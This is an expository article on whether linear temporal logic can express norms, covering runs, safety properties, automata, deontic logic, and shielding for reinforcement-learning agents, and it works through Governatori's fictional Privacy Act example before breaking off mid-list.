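# Temporal-Logic Constraints and Norms: Violation, Permission and Repair

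## What is linear temporal logic, and what is a norm?

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing sequences of states, such as the steps of a computer program or the movements of a robot. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking programs, and engineers now also use it to specify what learning agents must always or never do. A norm is a rule about how someone ought to behave, such as the rule that drivers stop at a red light. Logicians disagree about whether LTL can express norms. Critics, led by Guido Governatori, argue that a temporal formula describes what will happen, not what ought to happen. Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan have led the defence, arguing that LTL can describe exactly which courses of action comply with a set of norms.

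### Runs and formulas

A run, or trace, is a sequence of states, each labelled with the basic facts that are true in it. For example, three facts can describe a car journey: *red* (the light ahead is red), *stopped* (the car is not moving) and *home* (the car is at the driver's house). The car waits at a red light in states 0 and 1, drives on green in state 2, and is stopped at the house in state 3.

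LTL takes over the ordinary connectives of logic (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") and adds operators for time:

- X φ ("next"): φ is true of the run that starts one state later.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ is true of the run that starts at some state k, now or later, and φ is true of the run that starts at each state before k.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ is true of the run that starts at some state, now or later.
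- G φ ("always"): φ is true of the run that starts at every state, now and later.

X and U would be enough, since F φ abbreviates "true U φ" and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ. A bare fact such as *red* is true of a run if it appears in the label of the first state. Every formula, however long, therefore comes out true or false of a whole run. To work out the answer by hand, one evaluates the formula on each remainder of the run, starting from the right:

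| Formula | From state 0 | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *red* | true | true | false | false |
| *stopped* | true | true | false | true |
| *home* | false | false | false | true |
| X *red* | true | false | false | false |
| F *home* | true | true | true | true |
| G *stopped* | false | false | false | true |
| *stopped* U *home* | false | false | false | true |
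| G(*red* → *stopped*) | true | true | true | true |

The "from state 0" column shows whether each formula is true of the whole journey. F *home* is true because the car is home in state 3, and G *stopped* is false because the car moves in state 2. *Stopped* U *home* is also false because the car moves before it gets home. *Stopped* U ¬*red* would be true, since the light changes in state 2 and the car stands still until then. G(*red* → *stopped*) is true, though in states 2 and 3 the conditional holds trivially because the light is not red.

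LTL is defined on infinite runs, but this journey has only four states. We can repeat the last state for ever, as *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) does for programs that terminate, or use LTLf, which evaluates the same operators on finite runs. Both methods give the same table, but they give different results for some other formulas. For example, the car is parked in state 3, so X *stopped* is true there if that state repeats for ever, but false in LTLf because there is no next state.

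Combinations of G and F change more on finite runs. On an infinite run, GF *home* means that the car comes home again and again, while FG *home* means that it eventually comes home and stays there. De Giacomo and Vardi showed in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that on a finite run, both formulas are true exactly when the car is at home in the last state. They also note that LTL and LTLf describe only the run that actually happens, not the runs that were possible. No formula in either logic can therefore express that the driver could have turned left in state 2 but did not.

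### Safety properties

Engineers often use LTL for requirements of the form "this bad thing never happens". Alpern and Schneider treat a property as a set of infinite runs and call it a safety property if every run outside the set goes irreparably wrong at some identifiable point. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, state the same definition using bad prefixes. A bad prefix for a formula is a finite initial part of a run that no continuation can turn into a run satisfying the formula. A formula expresses a safety property if every run that violates it has a bad prefix.

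G(*red* → *stopped*) passes this test. If a car rolls through a red light in state 5, the first six states are a bad prefix, because nothing the driver does afterwards can undo the violation. F *home* fails the test because the car might still get home after any finite prefix, so no prefix is bad. It is a simple example of what Alpern and Schneider call a liveness property, which is a property that some continuation of every finite prefix satisfies.

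They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For *stopped* U ¬*red*, the safety property requires that the car not move before the light first changes, and the liveness property requires that the light change at some point. If the light is broken and stays red forever, a driver who never moves satisfies the safety property, but the run still violates the formula.

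The definition of a safety property concerns runs, not how a formula is written. A formula always expresses a safety property if its only temporal operators are G and X and negation appears only in front of basic facts, but this condition is sufficient, not necessary. The way a formula is written can also make a violation hard to see. In G(*p* ∨ (X*q* ∧ X¬*q*)), an example from Kupferman and Vardi, a single state without *p* is already a bad prefix, because *q* cannot be both true and false in the next state.

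### From formula to automaton

To use a formula in software, engineers usually translate it into an automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states that takes the labels of a run as input, one at a time. A deterministic finite automaton has an initial state, a transition function that gives the next state for each current state and label, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a finite run if it is in an accepting state after the last label. For every LTLf formula, some such automaton accepts exactly the finite runs on which the formula is true.

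An automaton for G(*red* → *stopped*) needs only two internal states, "clean" and "broken". It starts in "clean" and stays there until a label contains *red* without *stopped*. That label moves it to "broken", where it remains. Only "clean" is accepting. The automaton stays in "clean" throughout the car journey above, so it accepts the journey. The automaton for the negation, F(*red* ∧ ¬*stopped*), is the same except that only "broken" is accepting.

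A sink state, like "broken", is one that the automaton cannot leave, whatever input follows. Sinks are harmless in program checking, where a single violation is enough to reject the program, but they are awkward for an agent that has to carry on after breaking a rule. Some automata have no sinks. For example, GF *home* on finite runs means "home in the last state", and its automaton moves between two states as the car comes and goes.

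Infinite runs have no last label, so they need a different test. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if it passes through accepting states infinitely often. Safety properties can be checked without one, because every violation has a bad prefix that an ordinary finite automaton can detect. *Verification of Asynchronous Systems with an Unspecified Component* (2017) describes such an automaton. It has a single accepting state, which it enters on any violation and never leaves, so checking a system means checking whether it can reach that state.

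The size of an automaton that recognises every bad prefix of an LTL formula can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Kupferman and Vardi therefore suggest settling for an automaton that recognises at least one bad prefix of each violating run, which gives almost all the practical benefit.

### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Most norms are conditional, and O(*p*|*q*) means that *p* ought to hold whenever *q* holds. The traffic rule is O(*stopped*|*red*). When the light is red, the driver has an unconditional obligation to stop now. For a rule with no condition, such as "do not steal", *q* is trivially true. A prohibition of *p* is an obligation of not-*p*, so the ban on drinking at the wheel becomes O(¬*drink*|*driving*).

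Legal codes also contain constitutive norms, which have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a statute might provide that an electric scooter counts as a vehicle on a public road. Such a norm imposes no obligation by itself, but it determines which obligations the rider has.

Governatori (2014) argues in *Thou Shalt is not You Will* that obligations differ from other constraints because violating them produces no inconsistency. For example, a driver who runs a red light is in a situation that is illegal but possible. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) add in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* that if every violation made a set of norms incoherent, Adam's fall would show only that something was wrong with God's commands.

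Permission has a weak and a strong sense. Weak permission is the absence of a prohibition. No rule forbids whistling in the street, so people may whistle. Strong permission requires an explicit norm, usually an exception to a prohibition, like the one that lets an ambulance on call pass a red light. New rules affect the two differently. A town council can end the weak permission to whistle by passing a ban, but if a higher authority has expressly permitted something, a lower one can no longer prohibit it. Pigozzi and van der Torre take this point from the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin.

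Even weak permission is hard to define. Suppose the only norm is that anyone who works must pay tax, and we don't know whether Ann works. We can't yet derive an obligation for her to pay tax, so the simplest definitions permit her to work and not pay tax, which is absurd. Pigozzi and van der Torre note that stronger rules for deriving obligations avoid this result but are questionable once someone has broken a norm.

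### Rules that give way

A strong permission can override a rule only if the rule allows exceptions. A strict rule has none, so its conclusion is certain whenever its conditions are. A defeasible rule holds unless a stronger contrary rule or an exception applies. For example, "Drivers stop at red lights" is defeasible because a stronger rule permits ambulances to drive through them.

Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues (2007), in *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic*, set out how to reason with such rules. To conclude that a driver must stop, one first finds a rule that supports this conclusion. One then considers every rule that supports the opposite conclusion, and shows either that its conditions fail or that a stronger rule beats it. The logic also has defeaters, which can block a conclusion but cannot establish the opposite one. For example, once a customer has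 paid an invoice, a defeater blocks the conclusion that the obligation to pay continues.

Governatori and colleagues hold that without defeasibility nobody could distinguish exceptions from violations. For example, an ambulance on an emergency call and an impatient commuter may both drive through a red light, but only the commuter breaks the law. LTL is not defeasible, because whatever follows from a set of LTL formulas still follows after one adds more. An exception therefore has to go into the condition of the original rule, as in "drivers who are not on an emergency call stop at red lights."

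### Obligations in time

Obligations also differ in when they must be met. A punctual obligation is due at the moment its condition arises. A maintenance obligation requires something to hold continuously until a deadline, and an achievement obligation requires something to happen at least once before a deadline. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, gives each kind a violation specification, a temporal formula that becomes true when someone breaks the norm. In the table, *q* is the trigger, *p* is what the norm requires and *d* is the deadline. The banking and invoice examples come from Governatori and colleagues.

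| Kind | Everyday example | Moment of violation | Violation specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Stop when the light is red | *q* is true and *p* is not | F(*q* ∧ ¬*p*) |
| Maintenance | Keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account | *p* fails before the deadline has passed | F(*q* ∧ (¬*d* U ¬*p*)) |
| Achievement | Pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice | The deadline arrives and *p* has not happened | F(*q* ∧ (¬*p* U *d*)) |

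The formulas are stricter than the English in small ways. Under the achievement formula, for example, a customer who first pays in the same state as the deadline has paid too late. The labels also vary between papers. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, treat every O(*p*|*q*) as a maintenance obligation, although the violation condition for O(*p*|*q*) is the one in the punctual row.

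In all three rows, a finite stretch of the run is enough to establish a violation, so compliance is a safety property. For achievement obligations, this depends on the deadline. Without one, a duty to pay "at some time" is F *pay*, and the debtor has not definitely broken it at any point in an infinite run.

An obligation may continue or end when its deadline passes. A customer who misses a thirty-day payment deadline still owes the money. A baker who fails to deliver a cake in time for a wedding no longer has to deliver it, since the guests have gone home, but may lose the right to payment. Permissions can expire too, as when a shop lets customers return goods within thirty days of delivery.

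### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The standard model of its surroundings is a labelled Markov decision process, which consists of:

- a set of states and a set of actions;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action;
- a reward for each step, which may be negative;
- a labelling function, which lists the basic facts true in each state.

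As the agent moves, it produces a run, and the labels along that run determine whether an LTL formula is true of it.

A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The agent tries to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time *t* is the sum

r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + …

and r(t) is the reward at time *t*. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. It keeps the sum finite and makes early rewards count for more than late ones: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away is worth 7.29 now. In this arithmetic a traffic fine and a fuel bill are both just negative numbers.

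Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni describe two usual ways of imposing an LTL formula on such an agent. One is to combine the decision process with the formula's automaton into a product. Each state of the product pairs the agent's situation with the automaton's current state, which serves as a memory. A passenger on a railway platform is in the same situation whether or not she bought a ticket earlier, but the automaton for "buy a ticket before boarding" is in a different state in each case. A policy on the product can therefore send her back to the ticket machine if she has no ticket. The learning algorithm then looks for the policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. That maximum may be well below 1. On an icy road, for example, even the best policy leaves some chance of sliding through the red light.

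The other way is shielding, which engineers use with safety properties. They build a simplified model of the environment, including the behaviour of any adversaries, and compute how likely the agent is to violate the formula for each state and action. The shield blocks actions with a high probability of violation and lets the agent choose among the rest. A pre-shield acts before the agent chooses and offers it only the safe actions. A post-shield monitors the agent's choice and corrects it only if it would cause a violation. At a red light, for example, a pre-shield would disable a car's accelerator, while a post-shield would let the driver press the pedal but apply the brakes instead.

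## Does a temporal formula say what ought to happen or what will happen?

An engineer who wants a car to obey the rule about stopping at red lights can give it the formula G(*red* → *stopped*). The formula is true if the car stops at every red light, even in a country with no such rule. Governatori's argument against LTL relies on translating "forbidden" and "permitted" directly into temporal operators. LTL's defenders reply that nobody needs such a translation.

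### Obligation as "always", permission as "eventually"

The translation is tempting because the deontic and temporal operators share some laws. Write O*p* for "*p* is obligatory" and P*p* for "*p* is permitted". Most deontic logics treat P*p* as equivalent to ¬O¬*p*, and most also accept that O*p* implies P*p*. In LTL, F*p* is equivalent to ¬G¬*p*, and G*p* implies F*p*. Both laws therefore still hold when G replaces O and F replaces P. A prohibition of *A* becomes G¬*A*, and a permission of *A* becomes F*A*.

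But G*p* implies *p*, because "always" includes the present state, whereas an obligation that *p* does not imply *p*, because people often fail to do what they ought to do. By duality, *p* implies F*p*, so on this translation whatever happens is permitted. An early deontic logic that Ernst Mally published in 1926 had a related defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* notes that Mally's system made what ought to be the case equivalent to what is the case.

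Engineers still had a practical reason to try temporal logic. A model checker is a program that takes a model of a system and a formula, and works out whether the formula is true of every run of the system. For LTL, the running time can grow exponentially with the length of the formula but only linearly with the size of the system, so checking large systems is practical when the formulas are short. Governatori describes a revival of temporal logic for norms in the decade before his paper, in work on multi-agent systems (several programs acting in a shared environment) and on business process compliance (checking whether a company's procedures obey the law). He suspects that one cause was the success of model checking, whose pioneers won the Turing Award in 2007. Governatori and Hashmi (2015) made the same criticism of the business frameworks in *No Time for Compliance*.

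### Forbidden, and done all the same

Suppose an airline forbids smoking, but a passenger smokes one cigarette on a flight, in state 2. Nobody smokes in state 3, which repeats forever.

| Formula | Intended meaning | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *smoke* | She is smoking | false | false | true | false |
| G¬*smoke* | Smoking is forbidden | false | false | false | true |
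| F *smoke* | Smoking is permitted | true | true | true | false |

Under this translation, the passenger may smoke until she puts her cigarette out, and then the prohibition starts. If she had never lit it, the same airline rule would have been in force from the beginning.

"Smoking is forbidden and she is smoking" is an ordinary report, but its translation, G¬*smoke* ∧ *smoke*, is a contradiction, false in every state of every run. Rules about what to do after a violation then require nothing. For example, "If smoking is forbidden and she smokes, she must at some point pay a fine" becomes (G¬*smoke* ∧ *smoke*) → F *fine*, which is true whether or not she pays, because its condition is never true. Governatori found this problem in his own first attempt to formalise a rule about compensation.

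Letting a prohibition start in the next state, so that "forbidden" becomes XG¬*smoke*, avoids the contradiction only because the passenger never smokes again. In state 2 she is then smoking while smoking is forbidden, which is the right result. But if she lit a second cigarette in state 5, the prohibition would be false in state 2 and the first cigarette would be legal.

Translating permission as F also fails. F *whistle* is true only if somebody whistles sooner or later, so a permission that nobody uses would not exist. F is also the natural translation of an obligation to do something at least once, which would make "she may pay" and "she must pay" the same formula. Governatori admits that this use of F is counterintuitive, but he sees no better candidate, because if a permission is the absence of a contrary prohibition, and the prohibition is G¬*A*, then the permission has to be F*A*.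 Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, answer that "permitted" and "will eventually happen" have completely different meanings, so the failure discredits this translation and not LTL. Deontic logicians have also moved away from Governatori's premise. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, call it naive to treat permission as simply the dual of obligation, which leaves out strong permission. That weakens Governatori's argument for F, but it still leaves LTL with no formula that can express permission.

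Governatori's most general point is that a norm stays in force when it is violated. The airline's rule still applies while the passenger smokes, and it is the reason she gets a fine, whereas the formula G¬*smoke* is false of her flight. This matters in the kind of compliance checking that Governatori describes, where one writes both the behaviour and the norms as formulas and calls the behaviour compliant if the whole set is consistent. A violation makes the set inconsistent, and in classical logic everything follows from an inconsistent set, so one could derive both that the passenger owes a fine and that she owes nothing.

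The problem comes from putting the norm and the behaviour in the same set of assertions. If we instead evaluate G¬*smoke* on the record of the flight, "false" is an acceptable result and means that somebody smoked. The airline's rule still stands, just as a pass mark still stands when a student fails.

### Commands, reports of norms, and behaviour

Many philosophers hold that norms, such as the command "No smoking!", are neither true nor false. According to Broersen and colleagues, the mainstream response is to have deontic logic deal with normative propositions, which are statements about what a body of norms requires. "The airline forbids smoking" is a normative proposition, and it is true or false. "Nobody smokes on this flight" is also true or false, but it describes behaviour, and either statement can be true without the other.

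G¬*smoke* means that nobody smokes on this flight. Governatori's objections rule it out as a translation of "the airline forbids smoking", but not as a description of the behaviour the airline wants. Neufeld and Ciabattoni restated the difficulty in AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025). They wrote that obligations and permissions describe ideal or acceptable behaviour rather than what is actually the case, and that LTL is among the logics that have difficulty expressing this.

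For some norms, what ought to happen is also what will happen. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018) distinguishes norms that a system enforces by sanctions from norms that it regiments, meaning that it makes violations impossible. For example, a car with an ignition lock that tests the driver's breath never moves with a drunk driver at the wheel. "Drunk drivers never drive this car" is therefore true of every possible run, and nobody will ever need to report that the rule is in force but broken. Governatori's objections therefore concern norms that agents can break, including nearly all laws and any rule that an agent in training can violate and be penalised for.

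### Adding an operator for "ought"

Logicians were combining duty and time long before engineers began to use model checkers on norms. Richmond Thomason presented the first version of *Deontic Logic as Founded on Tense Logic* (Thomason, 1981) at a conference in December 1970. The published version argues that one cannot tell which inferences about obligation are valid without a theory of time. Governatori cites the chapter to show that the debate is old. But the chapter is not a precedent for reading "obligatory" as "always", because Thomason adds a separate operator O to a temporal logic and gives it its own truth condition.

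Thomason's central example is a promise. At 3:00 he promises his wife to buy a can of dog food by 4:00, but by 3:45 he has spent all his money on bubble gum and comic books. "You ought to get the dog food" is now useless as advice, since he can't, while "you ought to tell your wife that you won't get it" is good advice. Yet a recording angel listing his misdemeanours would say that he ought to have the dog food. Thomason concludes that "ought" depends on which choices one treats as open. Someone deliberating at 3:45 considers only the futures that are still possible, but someone passing judgement can consider the choices he had at 3:30.

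Thomason models time as branching towards the future. A history is one complete path through the tree of instants, and at each instant some of the histories passing through it are morally acceptable. In deliberation, O*A* is true at an instant if *A* is true there on every acceptable history.

This definition implies that if a bank is being robbed now, it ought to be being robbed, because the robbery is happening on every history that passes through this instant, including the acceptable ones. Thomason accepts this for deliberation, since no choice can change the present. For judgement, he evaluates "ought" at other instants, the ones that should have come about instead. In his example, a driver waiting at a red light sees in the mirror that the car behind is coming too fast to stop. He thinks back a few seconds, to when the other car could still have braked, and imagines the ways things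 might have gone properly from there. None of them includes a collision at this moment, so the car ought not to be about to hit him.

With this second definition, "That bank is being robbed, but it oughtn't to be robbed", which has the same form as "smoking is forbidden and she is smoking", can be true. This is because Thomason's models contain alternatives to what happened and a standard for choosing among them. An LTL formula is evaluated on a single run, which has neither. Many later systems also kept an operator for duty. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes combining a deontic logic with a temporal or action logic, rather than replacing one with the other, as a common approach.

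A different tradition defines "ought" instead of treating it as primitive. In the 1950s the logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed that "*p* is obligatory" means that not-*p* necessarily implies a violation. In LTL one might add a fact *viol* to the labels and write the smoking ban as G(*smoke* → *viol*). This formula stays true while the passenger smokes, as long as the label for that state includes *viol*, so the contradiction disappears. But the formula describes only a single run, so it doesn't capture Anderson's "necessarily". On a run where nobody whistles, G(*whistle* → *viol*) is trivially true, and whistling would count as forbidden.

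Anderson's idea therefore works better in logics that describe more than one course of events. Broersen and colleagues report that John-Jules Meyer applied it in 1988 to dynamic logic, a logic of actions and their results, where a prohibited action is one that leads to a violation. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes two further steps. One numbered the violation facts so that each belonged to a particular norm, although the system still could not represent several violations of the same norm. The other dealt with deadlines by moving the reduction to CTL\*, which extends LTL so that it can also express what is true on some or all possible continuations of a run.

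### Explicit and implicit representation

Neufeld and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "representing a norm in LTL". An explicit representation is an LTL operator that behaves as obligation does in deontic logic, and Governatori's criticism is aimed at this kind. Alechina, Dastani and Logan defend implicit representation, in which a formula describes the runs on which nobody violates the norm.

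Neufeld and colleagues call such a formula a compliance specification. It must be true of exactly the runs that break none of the norms in a given set. For a single obligation O(*p*|*q*), these are the runs in which no state has *q* without *p*, so G(*q* → *p*) fits.

The difference between the two kinds of representation is clearest when each is negated. The negation of "drivers must stop at red lights" is "drivers need not stop at red lights", which is a permission. The negation of G(*red* → *stopped*) is F(*red* ∧ ¬*stopped*), which means that somebody runs a red light, and neither formula describes what drivers may do. Alechina, Dastani and Logan point out in their 2018 survey that LTL can define either the runs that obey a norm or the runs that violate it, and that each formula is the negation of the other.

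A compliance specification also carries less information than the norm. G(*red* → *stopped*) is equivalent to G(¬*stopped* → ¬*red*), which is the compliance specification for a different obligation, that the light not be red while the car is moving. The first norm binds the driver and the second binds whoever runs the traffic lights. Both norms have the same compliant runs and therefore equivalent formulas, so a court could not determine from the formula which one was in force.

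Not every set of norms has a compliance specification. Neufeld and colleagues note that LTL cannot define every set of runs. For example, a doctor might tell a patient to take a pill every other day, starting today, and let her choose whether to take one on the days between. If the labels record only whether she takes a pill, no LTL formula is true of exactly the runs on which she complies.

### Testing the proof that no LTL operator is an obligation

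Governatori showed that one translation fails. Neufeld and colleagues set out to prove that every explicit translation must fail. The claim they refute has two parts. The first is that one can construct an LTL operator, here written Ought(*p*, *q*), that directly represents the proposition "*p* is obligatory when *q*". The second is that a run complies with O(*p*|*q*) exactly when Ought(*p*, *q*) is true of it. They also assume that there is at least one obligation with which some run complies, which is hard to deny. Their Theorem 1 then proceeds as follows:

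1. Suppose the operator exists, and take an obligation O(*p*|*q*) and a run that complies with it.
2. Since compliance matches truth, Ought(*p*, *q*) is true of the run.
3. Since Ought(*p*, *q*) means "*p* is obligatory when *q*", ¬Ought(*p*, *q*) should mean "*p* is not obligatory when *q*".
4. That is a permission, and nobody can violate a permission, so the run complies with it too.
5. Therefore ¬Ought(*p*, *q*) is also true of the run.
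6. A formula and its negation are now both true of the same run, which is impossible.

The idea behind the proof is sound. A driver who stops at every red light would comply with a law that requires her to stop and with a law that leaves her free to stop or not. The two laws cannot be in force together, so we cannot infer the law from her behaviour. Neufeld and colleagues likewise remark after the proof that a run can comply with both a norm and its negation, although it cannot make both true.

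The proof's weak point is the step from compliance with the permission to the truth of ¬Ought(*p*, *q*). The claim under attack matches compliance with truth only for obligations, but the proof needs the same match for negated obligations. Adding it leads directly to a contradiction. Every run complies with a permission, so ¬Ought(*p*, *q*) must be true of every run and Ought(*p*, *q*) of none, yet Ought(*p*, *q*) must be true of the runs that comply with the obligation. This argument does not depend on temporal operators. It would refute an obligation operator in any language where a sentence and its negation cannot both be true of a run, so it is not evidence of a special weakness in LTL.

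A defender can refuse the extra assumption and grant the match for obligations only. No contradiction follows, because G(*q* → *p*) satisfies everything that remains of the match, but the resulting operator does not mean "obligatory". Every run either complies with the obligation or violates it, so the match makes the negation of Ought(*p*, *q*) true of exactly the runs that contain a violation. "Drivers need not stop at red lights" would then be true whenever some driver ran one, and false whenever all of them stopped.

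The theorem's conclusion also follows from a violation, without negated obligations. On a run where the traffic rule is in force and a driver breaks it, Ought(*stopped*, *red*) is true if it represents the proposition that drivers must stop, but false if its truth matches compliance. This proof assumes only that the match holds for obligations and that people sometimes break rules that are in force. It builds on Governatori's point that norms can remain in force after they are violated.

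So one of the two parts of the claim must be dropped. Neufeld and colleagues keep the match with compliance and give up direct representation, so they end up with compliance specifications. Thomason's logic does the reverse. In it, O*A* can be true while *A* is false, so the truth of an obligation doesn't show whether anyone has met it.

### Who works out which runs comply?

Governatori anticipated the appeal to implicit representation. He concedes in his conclusion that his example defeats one particular formalisation and not LTL as such, since one could list all the runs that breach no norm and construct formulas from them. But he calls this useless, because people would have to work out beforehand which norms hold when and which runs violate them, and because checking a system against a specification derived from it will always give a positive answer. In the abstract of a later talk, he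 is less cautious and argues that temporal logic either misses aspects of normative reasoning or gives legally wrong outcomes.

The second reason applies only if the formula comes from the system being checked. A formula that comes from the norms can be false of a given system. Neufeld and colleagues build their formula from norms. Their algorithm takes a set of norms, written in a defeasible deontic logic, and a list of the basic facts that can appear in a label. For each possible combination of facts, a theorem prover derives what is obligatory. If something obligatory is missing from the combination, the algorithm marks the combination as bad. The specification requires that no bad combination ever occur.

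The facts *red* and *stopped* can combine in four ways, and the traffic rule makes only one of them bad, *red* without *stopped*. So the specification should be G¬(*red* ∧ ¬*stopped*), which is equivalent to G(*red* → *stopped*). The general formula that Neufeld and colleagues print needs a small correction to give this result. It includes only the facts that are true in a bad combination and omits the false ones, so here it would yield G¬*red*, which forbids the car from ever being at a red light.

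The method is slow, since even twenty facts give 1,048,576 combinations, but it has to run only once, before the agent starts training. It also handles exceptions and constitutive norms, because the theorem prover applies them when deriving what is obligatory.

This answers half of Governatori's remaining objection. People no longer have to classify the runs by hand, but something other than LTL still has to do the normative reasoning. The defeasible deontic logic determines which rule prevails and what follows from it, and the LTL formula records the result in a form that a model checker or a shield can use. Neufeld (2023) accepts this division of labour in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, which treats LTL as a limited logic for normative reasoning but still derives LTL specifications from certain sets of norms.

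## Does the Privacy Act example show that LTL fails on real law?

The main evidence against LTL is a single worked example, a fictional Privacy Act that Governatori based on Australia's privacy legislation of 2012. He reports that the real legislation has sections with the same logical structure. In outline, the act has three rules:

- Section 1: Nobody may collect personal information without a court order that authorises it.
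- Section 2: Someone who has collected personal information illegally has a defence if they destroy it before accessing it.
- Section 3: Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

The act defines personal and medical information so that they don't overlap. Suppose a company collects its customers' home addresses (personal) and blood-test results (medical) without a court order. It then realises it had no right to the addresses and deletes them unread.

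Section 2 excuses the company for collecting the addresses but doesn't permit it to collect them. If the company had been permitted to collect them, there would have been nothing to excuse. The exception in section 3 therefore doesn't apply, and collecting the blood tests was illegal.

Governatori put this scenario to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate lawyers, high court judges and law professors. All agreed without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. He calls the exercise "pseudo empirical", since only a court or another body with authority to interpret such an act could settle the question. Nobody in this debate disputes that the collection was illegal, but there is disagreement over whether LTL formulas can yield that result.

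### Five situations

Four facts are enough to describe a case:

- *A*: the company collects personal information.
- *B*: it destroys that information before accessing it.
- *C*: it has a court order.
- *D*: it collects medical information.

Governatori classifies the possible situations as follows:

| Situation | Status |
|---|---|
| *C* | Compliant |
| ¬*C*, *A* and *B* | Weakly compliant: the destruction compensates for the breach of section 1 |
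| ¬*C*, *A* and ¬*B* | Not compliant: uncompensated breach of section 1 |
| ¬*C* and *D* | Not compliant: breach of section 3 |
| ¬*C*, ¬*A* and ¬*D* | Compliant |

The company above fits both the second row and the fourth. Its breach of section 1 is compensated but its breach of section 3 is not, so overall it has not complied. The table also leaves out time. The company can only destroy data that it has already collected, so the formulas have to put *A* and *B* in order.

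### Governatori's formulas

Governatori's first attempt had a compensation rule that could never apply. It also contradicted itself whenever there was a court order, because G¬*A* (collection is forbidden) and F*A* (collection is permitted) can't both be true.

He removes this contradiction by moving each exception into the condition of the rule it overrides. The ban on collecting personal information now applies only if there is no court order, and the ban on collecting medical information applies only if collecting personal information is not permitted. Since F*A* is his translation of "permitted", he writes "not permitted" as G¬*A*.

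For compensation he introduces a new operator, ⊗. The formula φ ⊗ ψ can be read as "φ, or failing that, ψ", and it is true of a run in either of two cases:

- φ is true at every state.
- φ is false at some state, and ψ is true at that state or a later one.

Alechina and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to the ordinary LTL formula Gφ ∨ F(¬φ ∧ Fψ). So ¬*A* ⊗ *B* is true if the company never collects personal information, or if it collects some and then destroys it. The simpler rule "whoever collects personal information must destroy it" would be wrong because it would also bind a company that had a court order and needed to keep the data.

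The formalised act then consists of four formulas:

- N1: ¬*C* → (¬*A* ⊗ *B*). Without a court order, collecting personal information is forbidden, but destroying it compensates.
- N2: *C* → F*A*. With a court order, collecting personal information is permitted.
- N3: G¬*A* → G¬*D*. If collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information.
- N4: F*A* → F*D*. If collecting personal information is permitted, so is collecting medical information.

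### The disputed run

Governatori now describes the company's conduct as a run. There is never a court order. The company collects both kinds of information at t1 and destroys the personal information at t2. Nothing else happens before or afterwards. He counts a run as compliant if all four formulas are true from every state, and here they are:

| Formula | From t0 and from t1 | From t2 onwards |
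|---|---|---|
| N1 | True, because the company destroys at t2 what it collected at t1 | True, because it collects no more personal information |
| N2 | True, because there is no court order | True, for the same reason |
| N3 | True, because G¬*A* is false | True, because G¬*D* is true |
| N4 | True, because F*A* and F*D* are both true | True, because F*A* is false |

The formulas therefore classify the run as compliant, although the company collected the medical information illegally. This is Governatori's paradox.

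The mistake is in N3. Its condition should be that collecting personal information is forbidden, but G¬*A* means that nobody collects any. The company's illegal collection at t1 makes G¬*A* false, so N3 no longer requires anything of the company, which has obtained the exception in section 3 by breaking section 1.

The result also depends on timing. If the company had collected the blood tests at t2, one state after the addresses, then at t2 G¬*A* would be true and G¬*D* false. N3 would therefore be false, so the formulas would correctly reject the run. Under the act, this timing makes no difference, because the company has no court order at either time.

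N1 to N4 also rule out conduct that the act allows. A company that collects addresses illegally, destroys them unread and never collects medical information is weakly compliant by Governatori's own table, but its run makes N4 false because F*A* is true and F*D* is not. A company that has a court order but decides not to use it violates N2.

N1 can be false even when a company waits for its court order. Suppose the order is valid only at t1, and the company collects both kinds of information then and keeps them. Because there is no order at t0, N1 requires from that point that the company either never collect personal information or destroy some after collecting it. The company does neither, so N1 is false, although everything the company does is legal.

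Governatori notices part of this problem in a footnote, where he says that the third and fourth formulas together make F*A* and F*D* equivalent, and calls this side effect harmless for his purpose. It would be a problem for anyone who used the formulas to check compliance, because a company would have to collect both kinds of information or neither.

### Three formulas for three kinds of run

Alechina and colleagues replied in 2016 because people had begun to cite the example as an argument against using temporal logic for norms in general. They don't try to translate "forbidden" or "permitted". Instead they write one formula for each kind of run:

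- Fully compliant: G(*C* ∨ (¬*C* ∧ ¬*A* ∧ ¬*D*)). At every state, either there is a court order or the company collects nothing.
- Weakly compliant: F(¬*C* ∧ *A*) ∧ G((¬*C* ∧ *A*) → F*B*) ∧ G(¬*C* → ¬*D*). The company collects personal information without an order at least once, destruction follows each time, and it never collects medical information without an order.
- Violating: F(¬*C* ∧ (*D* ∨ (*A* ∧ ¬F*B*))). At some state without a court order, the company collects medical information, or collects personal information that it never destroys.

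They state that these formulas divide up all possible runs, and one can check this by asking at most three questions about a run:

1. Does the company ever collect medical information without a court order? If so, the run is violating. It can't be fully or weakly compliant, since both of those formulas rule this out.
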